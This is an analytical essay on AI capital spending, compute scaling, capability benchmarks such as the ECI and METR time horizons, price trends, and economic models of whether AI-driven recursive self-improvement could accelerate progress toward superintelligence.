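Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counted over $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion for the whole year, up from the about $640 billion they expected in January. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion in October, but it blamed suppliers for delivering computing capacity late.

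The companies can no longer pay for all of this from their earnings. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reported that Google, Amazon and Meta each spent more cash than they took in during the quarter, and that the four companies lost $900 billion in market value the day after their results. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest data-centre operators could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027 and fall $163 billion short of cash. Lenders and shareholders would have to cover the shortfall.

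In August, Epoch AI judged from Anthropic's expansion that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle (*AI data centers*). The October sell-off makes that less certain, but so far share prices have fallen more than companies' spending plans. Alphabet, Google's parent, expects to spend more than $300 billion in 2027, up from about $200 billion, according to the Taiwanese outlet UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期！* (2026).

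Epoch estimates that all AI capital spending will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output, and that the largest cloud companies have been increasing theirs by about 70% a year. To project how long such growth could last, we can assume that total spending starts at $1 trillion and grows 70% a year, while world output starts at $110 trillion and grows 5% a year, including inflation.

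| Year | AI capital spending | World output | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $1.0 trillion | $110 trillion | 0.9% |
| 2027 | $1.7 trillion | $116 trillion | 1.5% |
| 2029 | $4.9 trillion | $127 trillion | 3.9% |
| 2031 | $14 trillion | $140 trillion | 10% |
| 2036 | $202 trillion | $179 trillion | 112% |

Spending passes 1% of world output in 2027, 10% in 2031 and 100% by 2036. The dates aren't very sensitive to the growth rate. At the latest quarter's growth rate of 84%, spending still passes 10% in 2031, and at 50% it does so in 2033.

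The last row is impossible, so the growth has to slow within about ten years even if chips remain far from any physical limit. Spending ten per cent of world output is conceivable only if AI already earns enormous sums. Epoch notes that the world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year, so investors would have good reason to spend trillions on machines that could do much of their work. Such machines might also make output grow much faster than 5%, which would postpone the limit. Without such machines, investors would have to fund a tenfold increase in AI's share of the economy before seeing the returns.

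### When growth will slow

Forecasters disagree about when the slowdown will come. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He thought developers could increase reinforcement learning about tenfold before it used as much computation as pre-training, and perhaps tenfold again after that. His forecast is therefore about the end of scaling gains that take relatively little computation, and could come true even if chip production kept growing at its present rate.

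Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* also predicts an early slowdown, because larger projects take longer to build and cautious investors will want returns from one before they fund the next. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, forecasts that training compute will grow three or four times more slowly after 2027–2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. At that rate, an increase that took six years would take 20 to 25.

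That estimate is about right if AI's share of output stops rising. Supply would then grow 1.49-fold a year, mainly because computation gets cheaper. A tenfold increase would take nearly six years, compared with 17 months at the fivefold rate.

Epoch's analysis of May 2026 puts the change a little later. Once the leading developers have absorbed most of the world's chips, fourfold growth would require them and their suppliers to more than double capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. It doesn't expect progress to stop in 2029, because even constant spending would keep adding chips to the stock for years.

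*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, another forum post, is more optimistic about progress if spending stays flat. If methods improve threefold a year and hardware 1.4-fold, the same budget buys ten times as much effective computation every 1.6 years. But researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, so the threefold rate might not hold if the supply of chips grows more slowly.

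The chip and spending figures of late 2026 don't yet show who is right, but they allow a rough estimate of how much further supply can rise before it slows. Epoch's forecast of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is about 400 times the computing used in the Grok 4 run, and Colossus 2 already has the capacity for a run ten times as large as Grok 4's. If power and chips both reached the top of their ranges, a run could be nearly 4,000 times as large. Growing much beyond that by the early 2030s would require spending roughly a tenth of world output.

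This is enough for one or almost two more halvings of the gap to perfect prediction on the Chinchilla curve, where each halving takes 91 times the computation. It isn't enough to match another 100-fold step in pre-training through reinforcement learning, which by Ord's method would take an increase of between 4.7 and six factors of ten. With current methods, a developer who relied on reinforcement learning alone would reach the slowdown before matching that step.

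## What growing resources have bought so far

The compute used to train leading language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, so the steepness premise can now be compared with actual progress. When the supply of compute grows exponentially, capability rises exponentially if the compute it requires follows a polynomial curve, at a steady rate if the curve is exponential, and more and more slowly if it is super-exponential. Of the two main records of general AI progress, one has risen steadily and the other exponentially, and neither has clearly slowed.

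### The capability index

A single test makes a poor long-term record, because it stops separating models once they all score close to 100%. Epoch AI therefore combines more than three dozen tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using at least four scores for each model. The calculation gives every test a difficulty d and every model a capability q, and looks for the values that best fit

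share of correct answers = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(q − d))),

where a describes how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty gets half the answers right. Each further point multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor, so the ECI is a logarithmic scale, like Elo.

Since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, from 136.6 for o1-mini to 162.5 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026, 17 points above GPT-5, which was released 13 months earlier. That is a rise of nearly 16 points a year. Recent scores are uncertain by about three points either way, or two to three months of progress.

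Suppose training compute grew fivefold a year throughout. At 14 points a year, each point takes 12% more compute than the one before, and ten points take 3.2 times as much. At 16 points a year, ten points take 2.7 times as much. This is the exponential growth in compute needed that Dettmers describes. Another hundred points at 14 a year would take about 100,000 times today's compute, which would be available in seven years if fivefold growth lasted that long. Nobody knows whether superintelligence is 30 points away or 300, and the fivefold rate is an assumption for the closed models of 2026.

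### The length of tasks

The other record is METR's 50% time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and stood at around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3.

METR (2026) later re-estimated 14 models on a revised set of tasks. The horizon doubled every 196 days over the full series, but every 89 days for models released since 2024. In November 2026 METR published another update with longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing a report by The Information, says the horizon is now about a working week and doubles every 3.6 months.

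| Trend | Doubling time | Growth per year | Compute for tasks ten times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full series since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 18-fold |
| Reported in November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold | 5-fold |
| Models since 2024, as of January 2026 | 89 days | 17-fold | 3.7-fold |

The last column again assumes that compute grows fivefold a year. If the horizon grows g-fold a year, compute rises as the horizon to the power log 5 / log g. This exponent is 1.25 on the slowest trend and 0.57 on the fastest. Compute therefore grows polynomially with the horizon on all three trends, and more slowly than the horizon on the two faster ones.

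Extending the horizon from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours would take about 410 times the compute on the slowest trend and 15 times on the fastest. If compute grows fivefold a year, that would take 3.7 and 1.7 years respectively. The resulting agent would complete half of the projects that take a programmer a year, which is impressive but still far from superintelligence.

### One record on two scales

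The ECI seems to support the critics and the time horizon seems to refute them, even though both measures cover many of the same models. Naam's rule of thumb in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* is that, among the models METR had tested, about five ECI points corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon.

A gain of fourteen ECI points a year is then 2.8 doublings of task length, or a sevenfold increase. If compute grows fivefold over the same year, it is proportional to task length raised to the power 0.83. For the same models, compute per ECI point therefore grows exponentially while compute per hour of task length falls slightly. Epoch AI makes this conversion when it compares the two records, taking the logarithm of time horizons to put progress on a roughly linear scale.

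Neither scale is uniquely correct. An ECI point has no fixed value outside the tests. Hours are easier to interpret, but a 100-hour task isn't necessarily worth a hundred one-hour tasks. It may be worth much less if somebody can split it into short pieces, and much more if nobody can.

Over the range tested, the records are evidence against the idea that the compute needed rises super-exponentially with scores on either of these scales. If it did, yearly gains on the ECI would have shrunk as compute grew fivefold, and they haven't. Other improvements could have hidden the effect, though, because neither record isolates compute.

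As compute grew, developers also found better training methods, added reinforcement learning and let models reason for longer. Models that don't reason before answering gained only about 6 ECI points a year, from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 137.6 for GPT-4.5 in February 2025. If compute grew fivefold a year, ten points on that trend would take 15 times as much compute instead of three times. Reasoning models appear to need less compute per point partly because they use more inference compute on every question, which a count of training compute leaves out.

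Researchers also give different explanations for Anthropic's recent acceleration. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR examined the company's internal data for eleven weeks and found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before. METR ruled out extra compute as the reason and attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with research. Naam cites a separate analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute a large part of the speed-up to faster growth in spending and other inputs but don't settle what share AI itself contributed.

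### How much came from better methods

Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for training threefold each year, which is near the bottom of the range of estimates. Aaron Scher's estimate of about 60-fold is near the top. He looked at how soon developers matched an earlier model's score with a smaller training run. Matching an earlier model is easier than advancing the frontier, because a developer can train a small model on the output of a larger one, so his figure is weaker evidence about progress at the frontier.

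Researchers often multiply the growth in compute by the growth in efficiency to get "effective compute", the amount that would have produced the same result with the old methods. If ECI scores depended only on effective training compute, the 14 points a year would break down as follows:

| Yearly gain from better methods | Growth in effective compute | Effective compute for ten points | Points a year if methods stopped improving |
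|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5-fold | 3.2-fold | 14 |
| 3-fold | 15-fold | 6.9-fold | 8.3 |
| 60-fold | 300-fold | 59-fold | 4.0 |

The last row gives the critics some support. If methods improved 60-fold a year, more compute alone would have contributed little, and gaining ten points with unchanged methods would take 59 times as much compute. Progress would then depend on continued discoveries. But the compute needed to build superintelligence depends on the best method available at the time, and methods have never gone long without improving.

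The usual estimate was that better methods had cut training compute 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace these savings to particular discoveries. They retrained small models without important improvements and found that those improvements accounted for less than a tenfold saving. They estimated from the literature that improvements they hadn't tested added less than another factor of ten. Together, that is less than a hundredfold saving in eleven years, or about 1.5-fold a year at most.

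Most of the remaining gain came from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, with transformers. This change saves more compute in larger training runs, because transformers have a better scaling exponent. Suppose two designs perform equally well at some small budget, and the newer one's exponent is 20% higher. At 1,000 times that budget, the older design needs about four times as much compute to match the newer one. At a billion times the budget, it needs 63 times as much.

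With gains like this included, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a 6,930-fold saving in compute. So a better design can change how steeply compute requirements rise, even though Kaplan and colleagues found that adjusting a transformer's shape made little difference. But developers get the full saving only by scaling up, so if growth in the supply of compute slows, this part of algorithmic progress will slow too.

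The finding also weakens the same group's model of leading and "meek" developers. In that model, better methods help a $1,000 training run as much each year as a $340 million one, but in practice the cheaper run would probably gain much less.

### Falling and rising prices

Prices reflect better chips, better methods and competition, so they are a more direct measure of whether anyone can afford a capability. Gundlach and Thompson, two of the researchers behind that model, also worked on *The Price of Progress* (2025), which combined current and historical prices for running AI tests. It found that the price of a fixed level of performance had fallen 5- to 10-fold a year on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering.

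Epoch AI found even faster declines in the price per token, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the test and the score to be matched. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions, for example, fell 40-fold a year. The price of a finished answer can fall much more slowly, because a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens where an older model wrote a hundred. The steepest declines were the most recent in Epoch's data, and Epoch warned that they might not persist.

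Meanwhile, the best results have become more expensive. By one estimate, the price of running the leading model on a test has risen 3- to 18-fold a year. If the leading model costs $10 a task today, then on these trends the same performance will cost $1 or $2 in a year, while the new leading model will cost between $30 and $180.

A 2026 index suggests that the price per task may have stopped falling. OpenAI's own figures for its latest release suggest it is still falling. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Input and output tokens became only 20% cheaper, so most of the saving must come from using fewer tokens or from a larger discount on text the system has already processed.

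Lower prices don't necessarily reduce spending. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in October 2026 the median researcher at the company used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, 62% more than in September.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's attempt to measure what extra spending buys. METR compares the improvement an AI agent achieves on a given budget with what people would achieve for the same money. The agent's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which the two are equal. The agent achieves more than people would on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

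METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that a further 1% gain took people about 16 hours and cost roughly $2,500, including work on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models a budget of up to $10,000 per run.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both released in spring 2026, gained about 1% and 1.5%. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. This is good evidence that those agents faced steep costs on that problem, since their gains ran out while spending on human work could still produce more. But METR calls its estimate of the human cost very uncertain, and the agents started from a program that people had already spent two years improving.

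### ARC-AGI-1

ARC-AGI-1 shows how quickly a very expensive ability can become cheap. Each puzzle gives a few examples of coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, records both score and cost.

In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 solved 76% of the puzzles at about $200 a task. It solved 88% with far more inference compute, at an estimated $4,500 a task. Halving the failure rate therefore took more than 20 times the money, which is the kind of cost curve the critics have in mind. The dollar figures are rough because OpenAI never sold the preview version and the foundation revised its estimates more than once.

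By August 2025, GPT-5 solved 65.7% of the puzzles at $0.51 a task, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*. The o3 preview still held the record then. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 98% at $0.52 a task. In six months, the failure rate had dropped from about a third to a fiftieth at almost the same price. Gemini 3.1 Pro also beat the o3 preview's 88%, at less than an eight-thousandth of the preview's estimated price.

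Anyone who had used the two o3 results to project the cost of solving nearly all the puzzles would have been wrong by several powers of ten. However, ARC-AGI-1 was a famous target, and developers had good reason to practise on similar puzzles, so the price of ordinary work has probably fallen less. Falling prices on ARC-AGI-1 also didn't make the harder ARC-AGI-2 easy. GPT-5 scored only 9.9% on it, at $0.73 a task.

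### How far the measurements can be trusted

Time horizon estimates become unreliable as agents approach the longest tasks in the set. METR says most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less. It estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that there are few very long tasks and that METR often has to guess how long people would need for them. In January she had predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The February result convinced her that she had been too cautious, though she didn't take the exact number literally. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concludes that the apparent acceleration may be real or a statistical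 artefact.

METR later warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with those tasks. For the November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, used a broader set of evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tasks include longer and more open-ended ones. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The rapid growth in horizons therefore applies mainly to work that a program can check.

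Ordinary work is less tidy than a test, and agents handle much shorter tasks in it than test scores suggest. Naam compares horizons projected from the ECI with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use agents. At an 80% success rate, the agents handled tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjustments for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. The projections were 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google. Part of the gap comes from how tasks are timed, because an expert who knows the project can finish a task much faster than the generally skilled programmers METR uses to set its times.

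Naam also argues that progress is much slower on real work than on tests. OpenAI's own figures are mixed. Between March and October 2026, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46%. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%.

On METR's type of curve, the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time task length doubles. If we fit such a curve to each month's pair of results, the 50% horizon rises from a little under an hour to a little over two hours, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The calculation is rough, since it uses two groups of tasks and extends the curve well outside them. If it is roughly right, the agents finished many more of the hard tasks but hardly became more reliable on the short ones, so the resources needed for progress depend on which of those a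 user needs.

The software around a model, called a harness, can also change its score. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into unfamiliar game-like worlds without instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's system. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that the adapted harness let the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next, while the standard one discarded it. The 37-point difference came without additional training, so neither score can be converted into a training cost.

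A high index score doesn't guarantee useful work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Problems that nobody has solved

Superintelligence would have to do work that the best people can't, and neither record covers such work. METR measures a task's length in human working time, so a task that no person can finish has no length. The ECI depends mostly on questions whose answers people already know, and a model can't score above 100% on them. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* notes that GPT-6 Astra needed 51.7% fewer actions per level on ARC-AGI-3 than people did on average. That is a large margin, but the game tests only a narrow skill.

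Open problems in mathematics avoid this ceiling. Epoch AI's FrontierMath collection includes 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-6 Astra reportedly solved five of them at a total cost of more than $220,000, or about $3,200 per problem attempted and $44,000 per problem solved.

At the $150 an hour that METR assumed for the NanoGPT contest, $44,000 would pay a person for about seven weeks. It is hard to judge whether that makes the machine expensive, because some Erdős problems have defeated excellent mathematicians for decades while others have had little attention. The result also covers only one level of spending. Measuring how much more spending helps would require running the same model with a much larger budget, to see whether it solves six of the problems or thirty for $2.2 million.

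## Models and forecasts of AI improving AI

AI systems now do some of the research that gets more capability out of each unit of computation. If they did most of it and kept getting better at it, a process called recursive self-improvement, they might reduce the computation needed faster than each advance in capability increases it. Skeptics usually argue that each round of improvement would be smaller than the last.

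### Naam's shrinking steps

In 2014 Ramez Naam quantified that doubt. He supposed, by analogy with simulating molecules, that the work of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. In the original version, which Gwern quotes, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design only a mind 70% as intelligent as itself. The AI could do twice as much work as the team, which is enough to design a mind √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team, and so about 70% as intelligent as the AI.

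This leaves out that the team had already built a mind of level 2, which took four units of work under the square law. The AI does eight units in the same time and reaches level √8, or about 2.8. Naam's *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* now gives figures that fit this version. The AI designs a successor 40% more intelligent than itself, that successor designs one 19% more intelligent again, and no later AI exceeds twice the first AI's level.

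The same calculation works for other exponents:

| Work to design a mind of level q | First successor, relative to the first AI | Ceiling, relative to the first AI |
|---|---|---|
| q | 2 times | None |
| q^1.1 | 1.9 times | 1,024 times |
| q^1.5 | 1.6 times | 4 times |
| q^2 | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| q^3 | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |

Naam concludes that no takeoff happens unless the work of designing a mind grows linearly, or very nearly so, with its intelligence. This holds in his model, but a ceiling a thousand times above the first AI's intelligence would still leave plenty of room for superintelligence. His exponent is also a guess, since we can't infer how much computation it takes to design minds from how much it takes to simulate molecules.

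The model holds resources fixed, as Gwern objected. Suppose the research an AI does is proportional to its intelligence times the computation it can use. If that computation grows tenfold with each generation, the ceiling disappears. In the long run, intelligence then grows tenfold per generation under the square law and about threefold under the cubic law. This growth can continue only while the supply of computation keeps growing, so an AI that can't speed up its own supply of chips would still slow down when growth in that supply slows.

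In Naam's model, each AI also designs its successor from scratch. If each AI instead builds on the previous design, moving from level q to q + 1 takes about 2q units of work, and an AI of level q does that work at a rate proportional to q. Intelligence then rises by the same amount every year, without a ceiling.

### The growth equation

Steady growth of this kind is one case of a standard equation in which A, the level of capability or efficiency, improves at a rate of k × A^r. Here k sets the speed, and r describes how strongly each improvement helps with the next. If the first doubling of A takes a year, r determines how long later doublings take.

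| r | Time for the tenth doubling | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 512 years | The same amount every year |
| 0.5 | 23 years | Slower than exponential |
| 1 | 1 year | Exponential |
| 1.5 | 16 days | Infinite after 3.4 years |
| 2 | 17 hours | Infinite after 2 years |

When r is below 1, A keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time, and in theory A becomes infinite on a definite date. An r below 1 rules out this runaway growth, but superintelligence doesn't require an infinite A and may still arrive if it isn't many doublings away.

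In 1995 the economist Charles Jones offered a way to work out r. Ord explains it in the form that recent studies apply to AI. The model makes the rate of improvement proportional to L^λ × A^(1−β), where L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and β is above zero because people tend to make the easy discoveries first.

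In these studies, A is the efficiency of the methods, so doubling A halves the computation needed for a given capability. If AI does all the research, labour L equals computation times A. Substituting this into the model gives r = 1 + λ − β when computation is fixed. The loop therefore explodes if λ is larger than β, that is, if the extra researchers more than make up for the growing difficulty of the research.

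Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, because it reduces the computing needed for a given level of intelligence without raising that level. He regards the model as something of a lower bound because the same AIs could also work on becoming more intelligent.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

While a technology improves at a steady rate, the ratio λ/β equals the number of times its efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort, so the ratio can be estimated from historical data. The loop explodes if the ratio is above 1.

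*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites the best-known evidence that research gets harder, a study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues of industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Bloom's team found that doubling chip density took about 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. Critics often cite this finding as proof that self-improvement must stall.

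However, the same record gives a high ratio of about five. Density doubled every two years for 43 years, or about 21 times, while research effort grew 18-fold, which is about four doublings. Chip research became much harder, but progress would still have accelerated if better chips had increased the research workforce in proportion.

Naam argues against a takeoff by pointing out that Intel has long used its chips to design better chips, yet the time per doubling stayed roughly constant. It stayed constant because the chips did only part of the work, and the number of human engineers didn't double with each generation. AI could break that pattern only by replacing the engineers too.

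For AI methods, the ratio is much less certain. Cunningham and colleagues use 1 as their working value because both the efficiency of methods and the research effort behind them seem to have tripled each year. The estimates they collect of efficiency gains range from 1.5-fold a year in small training runs to tenfold a year for all methods combined. If research effort tripled in each case, the ratio could be from 0.4 to 2.1. Historical evidence on software therefore doesn't settle whether full automation would lead to an explosion.

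### The time per generation

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but developers release one system, use it for research and then train the next. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord shows that this difference changes what kinds of growth are possible.

If r = 2, A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year, then A becomes infinite after one year in continuous time. If every improvement instead takes a full year to complete, A goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, and so on. It grows faster than any exponential but is finite in every year. To reach infinity by a fixed date, the loop would have to run infinitely many times before then, which requires the time per generation to shrink towards zero fast enough.

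Continuous models also allow growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. For example, if A improves at a rate of A × log A, it grows doubly exponentially. Only a narrow range of continuous equations produces such growth, but Ord finds that it becomes the normal form of faster-than-exponential growth once each generation takes some minimum time.

A toy model from 1985 by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, shows how much depends on the time each generation of chips takes. If AI researchers take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on, the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on, until speed becomes infinite after four years. If no generation of chips can take less than three months, the first four doublings still take three years and nine months, but speed then grows 16-fold a year, which is ordinary exponential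 growth.

Ord thinks a minimum of this kind is likely. Designing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, and improving a model's pre-training takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but he expects the gains from that alone to run out quickly. He sketches a plausible course in which progress starts at its human-led exponential rate, speeds up as AI takes over the research, settles at a faster exponential rate and finally levels off.

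The critics would be right if growth levelled off below superintelligence, such as at the limits of silicon chips or neural networks. Ord's mathematics doesn't determine where growth would level off, and he warns that returns measured over a finite period can't show whether growth will explode. For example, if monthly growth rose from 10% to 20% to 30% and so on, A would grow faster than any exponential without ever becoming infinite.

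### Compute as the bottleneck

Automated researchers would also need chips for experiments. In a 2026 paper described by the Greek outlet InfoCom, Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and others write that full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand who now develop the leading models. That is roughly a thousandfold increase in labour, and the number of chips can't grow nearly as fast.

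How much the extra labour helps depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a common formula, research output is (½L^s + ½E^s)^(1/s), where L is labour, E is the computation for experiments and s = 1 − 1/σ. With a thousand times the labour and the same computation, the formula gives:

| σ | Meaning | Research output |
|---|---|---|
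| 0.5 | Labour is a poor substitute for experiments | 2 times |
| 1 | In between | 32 times |
| 2 | Labour is a good substitute for experiments | 266 times |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and computation is 0.5, even unlimited labour could only double output. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this elasticity for AI research from changes in the relative prices of labour and computation. Their estimates point in opposite directions, and Cunningham and colleagues, who include both of them, call the findings inconclusive. One unresolved question is whether experiments have to grow along with the models. If they do, a fixed stock of chips allows fewer and fewer useful experiments.

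Tom Davidson, who studies the effects of AI on growth, has responded to the bottleneck argument by saying that AI researchers could run smaller experiments and choose them better, and that more efficient methods would let the same chips run more experiments. His response is persuasive for improvements that show up at small scale. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the switch to transformers saved far more computation in large runs than in small ones, so researchers who tested only small models would underrate some of the best ideas.

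The philosopher David Thorstad says nobody has justified expecting sustained explosive growth. He argues that ideas get harder to find, that a single bottleneck can hold back a whole process, and that more computing power is only weakly linked to more intelligence. These are good reasons to doubt sudden runaway growth, but weaker reasons to doubt slower progress to superintelligence, which doesn't require explosive growth if people keep adding chips and improving methods.

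Some bottlenecks would let progress speed up at first and then slow it down. Suppose half of a training run's computation goes to a step that AI can improve and half to a step that it can't. Even if AI cut the first step's computation to zero, the run would still need half as much computation as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a given model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of network. They also warn that AI might become excellent at improving algorithms without improving nearly as much at other valuable work.

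### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues use Epoch's capability index to test roughly whether AI improving AI could sustain itself. On their figures, methods that cut the computation for training threefold add about seven points to a model's score. Because discoveries get harder, keeping up the pace then takes about three times as much research. For the process to sustain itself, the seven points would therefore have to make research three times as productive, or about 15% more productive per point.

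One estimate, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, is that the actual gain in research productivity has been about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents. At that rate, seven points make research less than twice as productive, and progress would slow if people stopped adding researchers and chips. According to the same analysis, though, the gain per point has been rising lately, and the loop of AI improving AI could become self-sustaining in the near future.

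The result is sensitive to the assumed ratio of 1. If methods improved tenfold a year while research effort tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7% per point and the loop would already be strong enough. But research effort may be growing faster than threefold, which would lower the ratio and raise the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computation spent on running coding models rose 100-fold in six months.

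A loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress considerably. At 9% per point, each improvement in methods eventually leads to another about 0.6 times as large, which leads to a third smaller by the same factor, and so on. The total is about 2.4 times the original improvement. People would still have to supply growing resources, but those resources would produce more progress.

Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* reached a more sceptical result the same month. He calculated that the loop of AI improving AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply about 1.7 times. Naam also said that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be making the same mistake.

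The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, doubts that it matters much whether AI improving AI leads to an explosion. Even without one, he expects AI to become strongly superhuman in most or all respects before long. This weakens Naam's argument as a case against superintelligence, because slow self-improvement affects when superintelligence arrives and what it costs but doesn't by itself make it unattainable.

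### The laboratories' own measures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Neither figure measures how much better the resulting models were. A line of code may also represent less progress than before, because code is easier to produce when a model writes it.

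According to InfoCom, Anthropic also estimated that its systems completed 26% of its AI research and development in August with only general supervision, up from about 1% a few months earlier. This comes closer to measuring automation, but a quarter of the tasks may not account for a quarter of the progress, especially if people still make the hardest decisions.

According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company's index of test scores in METR's review of its internal data had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

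Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Without AI's extra help, progress would then have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR considers the share very uncertain and allows for an overall speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress in the earlier period may also have been unusually slow.

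In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, the company would not necessarily move 12 times as fast. If AI makes half the work in a project 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast.

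METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, computation or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. This finding matters most for the argument about computing cost. However, Infobae reports that METR has no confidence in it, after changing its view of possible bottlenecks several times during the review. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

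Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removals in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster. Anthropic's interest in looking fast before its stock-market debut is a reason for caution about the reported speed-up. But KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's finding that the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

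Naam argued in September that progress had not accelerated, that agents could automate only short pieces of research, and that returns diminish. Noah Smith summarises this case in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* METR's review weakens the first argument. People disagree partly because they count different models. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as one jump followed by the old rate of progress. The estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when METR added unreleased models.

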